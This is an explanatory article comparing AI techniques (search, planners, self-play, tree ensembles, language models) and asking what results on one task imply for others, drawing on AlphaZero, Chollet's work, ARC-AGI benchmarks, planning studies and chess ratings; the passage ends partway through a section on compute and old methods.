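# Whether capabilities transfer across AI applications built from different techniques

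## What it means for a capability to transfer

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as playing chess, answering questions or reading medical scans. Engineers have always used more than one method. Some machines search through possible moves, some follow rules that experts wrote, and some contain a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers a computer tunes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Because all of these are called AI, people often treat a success with one method as evidence about the others.

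Three machines show why that inference needs care. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Watson beat the best champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. None of the three could play either of the other two games.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
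|---|---|---|
| Technique | A general method for building AI systems | Alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that cannot affect the choice |
| System | One built artefact, including its model, tools and surrounding software | Deep Blue |
| Task | A defined piece of work with a way to judge the result | Winning a game of chess |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems | ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids |
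| Application | A use to which people put a system | Reading scans in a hospital |
| Performance | The measured result of a system on a given task under given conditions | No losses in 100 chess games at one minute per move |
| Capability | What a system can do over a range of tasks and conditions, as inferred from performance | Playing chess well against any opponent at any speed |

Evaluators infer a system's capability from its measured performance, and their estimate can be too low or too high.

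The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives an example of the first error. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and runs its actions. The first harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have underrated what the model can do.

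The opposite error is to infer a broad ability from a narrow result. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Unlike a commercial chatbot, it was not pretrained on text, and its score gives no reason to expect that it could hold a conversation.

A system includes its harness, so strictly speaking, one model in two harnesses is two systems. People mostly ignore this and credit results to the model, which is harmless until someone claims that "the same system" can also do something else.

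### Four senses of transfer

*System transfer* occurs when a system does well on a task it wasn't built for. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo lacked this ability. An overview by the technology publisher O'Reilly, written after AlphaGo's victory, describes all three as single-purpose machines and notes that even Watson's later medical use required tuning to the new domain. Transfer can also fail between tasks much more alike than chess and Go. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a handcrafted harness, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game known in advance and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

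Newer models can handle a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. If OpenAI's claims hold, one generalist system (a system meant to attempt many tasks) can do two things with little in common. Its performance was still uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning between steps and summarises old context.

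Testing one system at one point in time is enough to establish system transfer, but the finding does not show how other systems rank or whether results are rising.

*Technique transfer* occurs when engineers use a technique to build a new system for another task and it works again. AlphaGo's method transferred in this sense. The O'Reilly overview, written before AlphaZero, said that AlphaGo's software could not master chess but that "the same general approach" probably could. AlphaGo had first learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go purely by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind generalized the method as AlphaZero, which mastered chess, as the overview had predicted.

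Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out how it works. A neural network takes a board position *s* and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search procedure then simulates many continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to promising positions and that it has not yet tried often, and it returns improved move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides of a game this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

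*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted outcome towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The third keeps the parameters small, with *c* setting its strength. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Nothing in this loop is specific to Go. To move it to chess or shogi (Japanese chess), the DeepMind team supplied the rules of the new game and an encoding of its board and moves. They also removed some techniques that worked only for Go. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had multiplied its training data by rotating and reflecting the board, which preserves the meaning of a Go position but not of a chess position. AlphaGo Zero could also ignore draws, but the new version had to include them in its estimate of the outcome. The team used the same settings for all three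 games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. Success was not assured, since Silver and colleagues thought chess and shogi suited this kind of network less well than Go, because their rules depend on where a piece stands and a queen can cross the board in one move.

AlphaZero played 100-game matches under conditions that the DeepMind team chose. It won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, drew 72 and lost none. Against the shogi champion program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40.

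None of this involved system transfer. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the network that beat Stockfish had never learned Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. That is fair if "general" describes the architecture and training method, but no single trained player had mastered all three games.

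The work needed to transfer a technique also varies widely. Alpha-beta search had already moved from chess to shogi before AlphaZero, and the strongest shogi engines used it, but it needed many adaptations to the game. AlphaZero needed far fewer changes.

*Score correlation* describes a whole population of systems that take the same two tests. The scores correlate if systems that do better on one test also tend to do better on the other, even if no system is good at either. The Decoder reported that when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, four leading models scored 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and 0.00%. If the four had finished in the same order on a mathematics exam, the rank correlation would have been perfect, but all four would still have failed the ARC-AGI-3 games. Very capable systems can also show little correlation, because once they all score close to 100% on a test, their scores barely differ.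 No correlation can be computed for the three champion machines, because Deep Blue has no score at Go and AlphaGo has none at Jeopardy!. Where systems do have scores on many tests, a statistician can ask whether a single general factor could explain them, as psychologists do with human test results.

*Shared progress* means only that results in several fields improve over the same period, whatever the cause. Between 1997 and 2016, machines overtook the best humans at chess, Jeopardy! and Go. The O'Reilly overview roughly sorts the methods into exhaustive search trees for Deep Blue, rules for Watson and pattern matching for AlphaGo. No system moved from one contest to another, and no single technique won all three. The same overview attributes the wider rise of AI to faster hardware, more data and better algorithms. Causes like these can improve unrelated techniques at the same time. When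 they do, progress in one field is a sign of progress in another, even though neither field contributed to the other.

A technique can also transfer without the two fields advancing at the same pace. Chess programs built on alpha-beta search surpassed the human champion in 1997, but shogi programs built on a similar search had "only recently defeated human champions" when Silver and colleagues wrote twenty years later.

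### Chollet's account of generalisation

François Chollet, who designed the first ARC benchmark while a researcher at Google, draws a related distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and argues that AI researchers kept measuring skill while hoping for the ability to acquire it.

Chollet argues that skill at a task is good evidence of general ability in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, and others can reasonably expect that person to learn other hard things. A machine's makers can give it skill in two other ways. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or they can supply training data until hardly any situation is new. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that matches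 each new input to the nearest one it has stored. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game, but it would have learned next to nothing about the next one. He writes that Deep Blue's builders ended up with a machine and knowledge that extended only to similar board games.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, after allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from both. Formally, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program". During training, the task presents a situation, the skill program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the intelligent system revises itself and writes a new program. During evaluation, the last program responds to new situations without the intelligent system's involvement. In these terms, AlphaZero's training procedure is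 the intelligent system and its finished chess network is a skill program.

Chollet also ranks how far a system can stretch:

- With no generalisation, nothing new can come up. A tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible board is an example.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar kind, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts fresh ones.
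- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no example outside living things.

A situation may be new to a system but familiar to the engineers who prepared the system, so he reserves the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that are new to both.

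System transfer is the closest of the four senses to this, but a single model that does many things well after training on an enormous range of material still fully counts as system transfer. Chollet would also want to know how much data each skill took and how unfamiliar the tasks really were. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a test's tasks can become familiar to a model. A developer has a model generate millions of puzzles in the style of the test, checks the solutions automatically and trains on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while reasoning about a grid of bare numbers, used the benchmark's own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt never mentioned it.

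Technique transfer differs in another way, because the engineers who rebuild the system may do part of the generalising. AlphaZero needed little of their help, but it trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions for each game. It transferred well as a technique, but it looks much less impressive on Chollet's measure, which counts experience against a system. Score correlation and shared progress are even less like his measure, because they describe populations and periods, while his measure compares one system with what it and its makers had already encountered.

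In 2019 he wrote that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games that he knew of, and that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation. The ARC Prize foundation, which he co-founded, now credits reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer) with some real ability to adapt to new tasks, though it argues that this ability stays tied to what they learned in training. In September 2026 ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels it was compared on. By the benchmark's own measure, the model acquired skills as efficiently as humans. ARC Prize nonetheless declines to call it generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*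 (2026) objects more sharply that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

### The question

Two systems can earn similar scores on the same test and still justify different expectations about other tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), a self-published paper, reports 13.33% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 from a program that searches for short symbolic rules and contains no neural network. The third-placed entry in the 2025 ARC competition, which relied on neural networks, scored 12.64%, though the comparison is loose because the competition used private questions and the paper used public ones. Case and Danger then rebuilt their method to recover differential equations from noisy measurements. Their ARC-AGI-2 score may be evidence of how well rule search would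 do on other tasks, but it is no evidence that a neural network would do equally well on them.

So the technique behind a result matters as much as the result, and the question takes this form. Given a result on task A from a system built with technique X, what may one infer about task B:

- for the same system;
- for a new system built with X;
- for systems built with a different technique, Y?

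## How the main AI techniques differ in what they can do

A technique can work on a new task only if someone can supply the inputs it requires. A chess engine needs exact rules, a credit-scoring program needs past loans with known outcomes, and a language model needs a request in words. Five families of technique account for most of the systems that people cite in debates about AI. They differ in these requirements, and also in what they guarantee, how their resource needs grow and how they fail.

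### Alpha-beta search

Alpha-beta search plays games in which two sides take turns and both see the whole board. Engineers supply the rules and an evaluation function, a formula that scores any position. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards. It assumes that it will pick the move with the highest score and that its opponent will pick the reply with the lowest:

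V(*s*) = max V(*s*′) on the program's turn, and min V(*s*′) on the opponent's turn

Here *s*′ runs over the positions one move after *s*, and at the end of the look-ahead V is simply the evaluation function.

The program saves work by skipping moves that cannot affect its choice. Suppose move A guarantees a score of 3 whatever the opponent does. If the program then finds that one of the opponent's replies to move B limits the score to 2, it can drop B, because checking the other replies could not raise B's score. The final choice is the same as if the program had examined everything.

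With *b* legal moves per turn and a look-ahead of *d* turns, a full search scores *bᵈ* final positions. Pruning cuts this to about 2*b*^(*d*/2) if the program tries the best moves first. *AI and Play, Part 2* (Hsu, 2020) puts *b* at 38 for chess and 361 for Go, the number of points on an empty board. A full search four turns ahead therefore scores about 2.1 million positions in chess and 17 billion in Go, while a perfectly pruned search scores about 2,900 and 261,000. The technique also worked poorly in Go because nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for the game by hand.

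The search guarantees the best move for that depth and that evaluation function, which may not be the best move in the game. If a loss lies one turn beyond the look-ahead, the program can still choose a move that leads to it. The technique also does not apply to tasks with no moves and no opponent, such as reading a scan.

### Symbolic planners and satisfiability solvers

A planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It needs a formal description of the problem, which researchers usually write in a notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each requires and the facts it changes. Another lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The planner searches from state to state, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Modern planners compute that estimate from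 the description itself, for instance by assuming that actions never make a true fact false. The same planner can therefore route lorries, run lifts or schedule sandwich making without changes to its code, if somebody writes the files for each problem.

A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either returns values that make it true or proves that none exist. For example, no values satisfy all three of the conditions "*x* or *y* is true", "*x* is false or *y* is true" and "*y* is false". The third condition makes *y* false, so the first requires *x* to be true, which violates the second. On larger formulas the solver also has to try values, and when a combination leads to a contradiction, it records a new condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Engineers can use a solver for planning by writing a formula that can be made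 true exactly when a plan of *k* steps exists, and raising *k* until the solver finds a plan.

A correct planner is sound, meaning that every plan it returns works in the world as described. Many planners are also complete, so with enough time and memory they find a plan whenever one exists. But the number of states can double with each extra fact, so a planner usually fails by running out of time or memory and returning nothing. It can also return a plan that is correct for the description it was given but may fail in practice because the description omitted something important. Wu's method, a symbolic technique for proving geometry theorems, similarly depends on someone first putting the theorem into equations.

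### Tree search with learned evaluation and self-play

AlphaZero replaces a handwritten evaluation function with a neural network that it trains through self-play. Engineers still have to supply a clear final score and either the rules or a simulator that shows the result of each move.

The network makes the search much more selective. Hsu reports that AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the engine it beat. But the program loses alpha-beta's exact guarantee. The search converges on the best move as the number of simulated games grows without limit, but at any practical number it can miss a refutation to which the network gave a low probability. Most of the computation happens in training, before the first real game.

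Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, works poorly without a fast, accurate simulator. Hsu reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it too inefficient to produce human-level intelligence, because time in the real world cannot be sped up as it can in a computer game. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but it cannot test drugs on millions of patients.

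Engineers have since combined this family with alpha-beta search. The strongest alpha-beta engine, Stockfish, now scores positions with a small neural network. The Stockfish team trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

### Tree ensembles for tabular data

A tree ensemble predicts one column of a table from the other columns. It needs labelled rows, which are past cases with the right answer filled in. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and gradient boosting, the most common version, adds trees one at a time:

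*F*ₘ(*x*) = *F*ₘ₋₁(*x*) + *ν hₘ*(*x*)

Here *hₘ* is a new tree fitted to the errors of the sum so far, and *ν* is a small step size.

If three flats of 50, 100 and 150 square metres sold for 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 euros, gradient boosting starts by predicting the average, 200,000, for all three, so its errors are −100,000, 0 and +100,000. The first tree might split the flats at 75 square metres and assign a correction of −100,000 to the smallest flat and +50,000 to the other two. With a step size of one tenth, the method applies a tenth of each correction, which changes the predictions to 190,000, 205,000 and 205,000. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

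Training an ensemble of decision trees takes little computation, and the amount grows roughly with the number of rows, columns and trees. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the ensemble's error on rows kept back from training is a fair estimate of its error in use. The method fails when conditions change, and it cannot extrapolate. If the largest flat in the training data is 150 square metres, an otherwise identical flat of 400 falls on the same side of every split, so the ensemble gives both the same price. A table of flats also has no columns in common with a table of hospital patients, so engineers must train a new ensemble on patient data.

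### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. To answer a request, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The user of a language model supplies only text, so the same model can attempt a legal summary, a poem and a chess move. The computation required grows with the length of the text the model reads and writes, including a reasoning model's intermediate steps, and not directly with the number of possible solutions. The model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so nothing guarantees a correct answer. Its wrong answers therefore often look like correct ones, whereas a planner that fails usually returns nothing.

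The table applies these requirements to four tasks.

| Task | Alpha-beta search | Planner or solver | Self-play search | Tree ensemble | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | Strong | Poor fit: a plan assumes no opponent | Strong | Poor fit: a position is not a simple row | Plays, far below engines |
| Route lorries on a known map | No opponent | Strong | Possible with a simulator | Can estimate times, not choose routes | Possible, needs checking |
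| Predict loan defaults from records | No moves | No goal to reach | No game to play | Strong | Possible, weaker footing |
| Summarise a contract | No moves | No formal description | No clear score | No columns | Strong |

An entry such as "no columns" means that the technique cannot start, and neither more computing power nor better results at chess or routing would change that.

### One problem, two techniques

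A planner and a language model reach an answer differently in Blocksworld, a standard test for planners. In this test, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the hand can pick up a block, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a prompt with a four-block problem as its solved example. Block b2 is on the table, b4 is on b2, and b1 is on b4, while b3 stands alone. The goal is to have b2 on b1 and b4 on b3.

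A simple planner lists every state that it can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. Only two actions are legal at the start, unstacking b1 and picking up b3. The search meets 2 new states after one step, then 3, 3, 7 and 11, and none of them satisfies the goal. At the sixth step one does, and the planner reads the plan off the path that led there:

1. Unstack b1 from b4.
2. Put b1 down.
3. Unstack b4 from b2.
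4. Stack b4 on b3.
5. Pick up b2.
6. Stack b2 on b1.

The search has covered every shorter sequence, so it has also proved that no five-step plan exists. Four blocks allow only 125 states, but ten allow almost 59 million arrangements even with the hand empty, which is why practical planners need distance estimates.

A language model gets the same files as text and does not list the states. In its written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). On the four blocks, this method gives a valid plan of eight actions, two more than necessary, because it puts b4 on the table before stacking it on b3. If the model leaves out the line "put b1 down", the plan fails at the next action, because the hand is still holding b1.

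A checker can immediately find errors in a language model's plan. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses the actions, tests each action's conditions against the current state, and then tests whether the final state meets the goal. A language model that plans unreliably is therefore still usable where the task has a formal description, which most everyday requests lack, because users can discard the bad plans.

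### Planners against language models

Corrêa and colleagues ran the main direct comparison of language models and planners, and the revised version of their paper includes models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The domains include Blocksworld, lifts, planetary rovers and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each language model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the formal files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The planners were LAMA, a long-standing baseline, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. An independent validator checked the models' plans, and valid plans of any length counted.

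The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string. A planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so its score cannot change, but a language model can no longer use the meanings of words such as "truck" and "drive".

| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
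| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

This overturns the verdict of studies from 2023, which found that language models planned badly and did much worse when names were disguised. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes that finding as a sign that the models relied on learned word associations. The loss from renaming has shrunk from total in GPT-4.1 to about 6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

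The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, and 45 against 30 in a domain about collecting spanners. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models excel where the plan repeats a pattern. In the rovers domain, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA 34. Without the sandwich and spanner domains, the order reverses: Scorpion Maidu solves 181 of the remaining 270 tasks, LAMA 171 and Gemini 156. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of domains, and with one attempt per task, a gap of a few tasks means little.

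Recognising familiar domains does not seem to account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. In its written reasoning, the model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, for example recognising Sokoban in a puzzle made of random strings, and never identified the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group.

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues limit their claim to finding any valid plan, and write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

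Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind dispute that for some problems. They gave their company's Gemini 3 Pro increasingly large Blocksworld problems. In most of them, each tower held at most one target, meaning a block named in the goal. The shortest plan for these problems takes two actions for every block that covers a target, plus two for each target after the bottom one. In one 50-block problem, the goal was to put b3 on b16, with seven blocks on top of b3 and three on top of b16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions. The problem listed its facts in shuffled order, so the model first had to work out which blocks stood above which. The summary of its reasoning shows it doing this one block at a time.

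In the series with a growing number of target blocks, both planners stopped solving problems at around 25 targets, while Gemini found some shortest plans with more than 100. The paper's summary describes "near-perfect precision", but Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in that series and only 21% by a shortest plan. When each tower held two target blocks whose moves interfered, it again solved about 58%, but just 10% by a shortest plan. The comparison also put the planners at a disadvantage. The search that guarantees shortest plans had 60 seconds per problem and solved none. Even LAMA failed on the smallest problems of one series, although in tests by Corrêa and colleagues it solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, with 5 to 477 blocks, when it had half an hour for each.

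When Gemini succeeded in the study, it wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, however large the problem. This is consistent with working through one tower at a time without comparing whole arrangements. That approach would also explain why Gemini can handle problem sizes at which a general search has too many arrangements to check, and why it does worse when the towers interfere with one another. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the same problems as operations on an abstract graph, with the table as a root node and the hand as a temporary one. Gemini still solved many of them, though it began to fail earlier.

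### Chess engines against language models

Chess gives a more lopsided result. The newest ratings come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard on which language models play one another and a few programs with fixed ratings. A model receives the position as text and replies with a move, and it forfeits the game if it makes two illegal moves in a row. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models with 2243, a strong club player's rating on the chess site Lichess. That rating is based on 13 games, with a 95% interval from 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra had 1996 after 61 games, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had 1334. A program that moves at random is rated 400.

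Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in a variant with shuffled starting positions. That rating comes from games among engines, so the Lichess figures can't be subtracted from it. The leaderboard does provide one direct measure through Eubos, an engine rated 2357, far from the top of its field, which has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other. Stockfish's developers say their program is stronger than any human even on old hardware. When Google opened its own arena for games between models, it wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

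Language models' chess also improves unevenly. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without reasoning steps, scores 1643 on the leaderboard, well above GPT-5's 1085. GPT-5.5 at its high setting, released in April 2026, scores about the same as a player making random moves. Evidently, a model's training matters a great deal for this skill. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) supports this. It trained a Llama model, an ordinary language model, on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, which is grandmaster level. A smaller model in the same study, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White, reached about 2000 as White but only 1301 across both colours.

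Results on single chess positions show the gap without relying on rating scales. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the best frontier model solved under 40%. Two of the five human players tested, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 15 of 20 puzzles from a sample slightly harder than the full set. The answers come from Stockfish, so the benchmark cannot test Stockfish itself.

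*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models in full games, and most failed before chess skill mattered. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random, and it could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Models without reasoning steps won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% by breaking the instructions, such as by repeatedly giving invalid answers. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average. Only o3, at medium effort, won every game.

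The researchers then set the better models against the Dragon engine with its strength turned down. The lowest of its 25 levels corresponds to a rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125. Elo ratings, the standard scale in chess, predict a player's average score from the difference between two ratings:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₒ − *R*) / 400))

Here *R* is the player's rating and *R*ₒ the opponent's. The best model tested, o3 at low effort, was rated about 758. By the formula, it would score less than one point in a million games against Dragon's top level, which is rated about 3250. The formula is unreliable across so large a gap, but the order of magnitude still indicates how much weaker o3 is.

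Language models match planners but lose badly to chess engines, probably because errors have different consequences in the two tasks. In Corrêa and colleagues' tasks any valid plan counted, and many domains have a simple method that always works, such as clearing every block to the table. No such method works in chess against a good opponent, who looks for the one reply that refutes a move. Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini, at medium effort, made a serious blunder on 4.2% of its moves even against random play. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a 40-move game is about 82%. An engine finds most such blunders by looking a few moves further ahead. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), written for Google, contrasts engines that calculate with language models that recognise patterns. The planning results suggest that this understates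 what language models can do, since they can carry out long chains of steps, but it describes the difference in chess quite well.

### Hybrid systems

Engineers can also combine two techniques in one system. Usually, a language model translates a request into a formal description, a solver computes the answer, and the model puts the answer into words. This gives the user the language model's flexibility and the solver's reliability. For the four blocks, a user would write "put block 2 on block 1 and block 4 on block 3", the model would produce the files, and the planner would return the six actions.

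But neither component gains the other's ability. The planner still cannot read English, and the model without the planner plans no better than before. The hybrid's score therefore measures the combination and is not evidence of what the model can do alone. Corrêa and colleagues switched off tools for this reason. With access to Stockfish, a language model could play chess at Stockfish's level by passing on its moves, but its results on Epoch AI's puzzles without the engine would not change.

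Each component can also still fail in its own way. If the model writes "b1 on b2" when the user asked for b2 on b1, the planner returns a correct plan for the wrong tower, and the validator approves it. A planner can also run out of time on large problems. This happened in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), where language models wrote the Blocksworld problem files and a planner did the search, so the paper evaluated the files instead, by comparing them with correct ones.

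Combining language models with formal planning works very well when problems are small enough. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot-planning method that does this with openly available models, solved 98 to 100% of Blocksworld problems, both in the plain version and in one whose goals use different words from the action descriptions. An earlier method, NL-PDDL, solved 70% in each version. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, EvoPlan also solved every problem with disguised names.

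Other hybrids use the language model less often, because calling it at every step of a search is slow and expensive. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models write short programs once, and a planner then runs them to choose actions or estimate the distance to the goal. The programs are competitive with ordinary planners on easy domains.

Researchers can also train a language model on a solver's output. *Search, Fail, Recover* used a classical planner to solve thousands of Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 12 blocks, turned the solutions into text and trained a language model on most of them. The trained model answers without the planner, so any skill it shows is its own. The planner's guarantee doesn't apply to the model's plans, so each new plan still needs to be checked.

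## Old techniques that faster hardware made useful

Around 1950 Alan Turing devised a procedure for playing chess that no computer of the time could run. Working out one move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes, and the procedure looked only two moves ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a computer from 2017 needs less than five milliseconds for the same work, which makes it at least 180,000 times as fast. A program can use that speed to look further ahead, which is most of what a chess program needs to play better.

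A technique is compute-limited if more computation alone would substantially improve its results. Researchers can know such a technique for decades and still dismiss it, because it performs badly at the scale their hardware allows and they can't tell from those results whether the method is wrong or the machine is too slow.

An old technique can take a long time to become useful, because performance often improves only steadily even when computation grows exponentially. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with about 242 more Elo points in chess. Between 1957 and 2019, the computation used by chess programs grew by a factor of 10⁸. Those eight tenfold increases correspond to about 1,900 points, roughly the difference between a beginner rated 600 and a grandmaster.

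Some techniques gain little from faster hardware. If each extra variable in a problem doubles the search time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

### Rerunning the old method

One test is to run the old method unchanged on new hardware, though "unchanged" can mean either the same program or the same method at a larger scale. A chess program searches deeper on a faster machine, given the same time per move, without anyone altering it. A neural network doesn't grow by itself, so somebody has to make it bigger, give it more data or train it for longer.

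The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reconstruction of a 1989 neural network shows the difference. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the original to read handwritten postcodes, using 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. It had about 1,000 neurons. In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Karpathy calls it the earliest real-world use he knows of a neural network trained from end to end with backpropagation. This standard training method compares the network's output with the right answer and passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how to adjust each weight.

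Karpathy rebuilt the digit-reading network with modern software. According to a Chinese-language summary, *深度神经网络*, training now runs about 3,000 times faster. That speed cannot make the network more accurate, because the same calculation produces the same network. According to the summary, newer training methods cut the error on test images by 60%. They included Adam (which adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight), slightly altered copies of the training images, and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). These are better algorithms, and they did not change the network's size. *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), Chameleon Cloud's classroom version of the exercise, notes that such methods don't change the time the network needs to read a digit.

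So a rerun tests whether a technique is compute-limited only if the technique actually uses the extra computation.

### Plain networks on graphics cards

Cireşan and his colleagues at a Swiss institute used faster hardware to train multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. By 2010 most researchers had moved on to more elaborate designs. Deep perceptrons seemed no better than shallow ones, and they were hard to train because the error signal shrinks as it travels back through the layers. If each layer passes on half of the signal, only 1/512 of it remains after nine layers.

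Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether these networks were unsuitable or just needed more training. Finding out could take weeks or months on an ordinary processor, so they used a graphics card, which ran the training calculations about 40 times faster. They trained five networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

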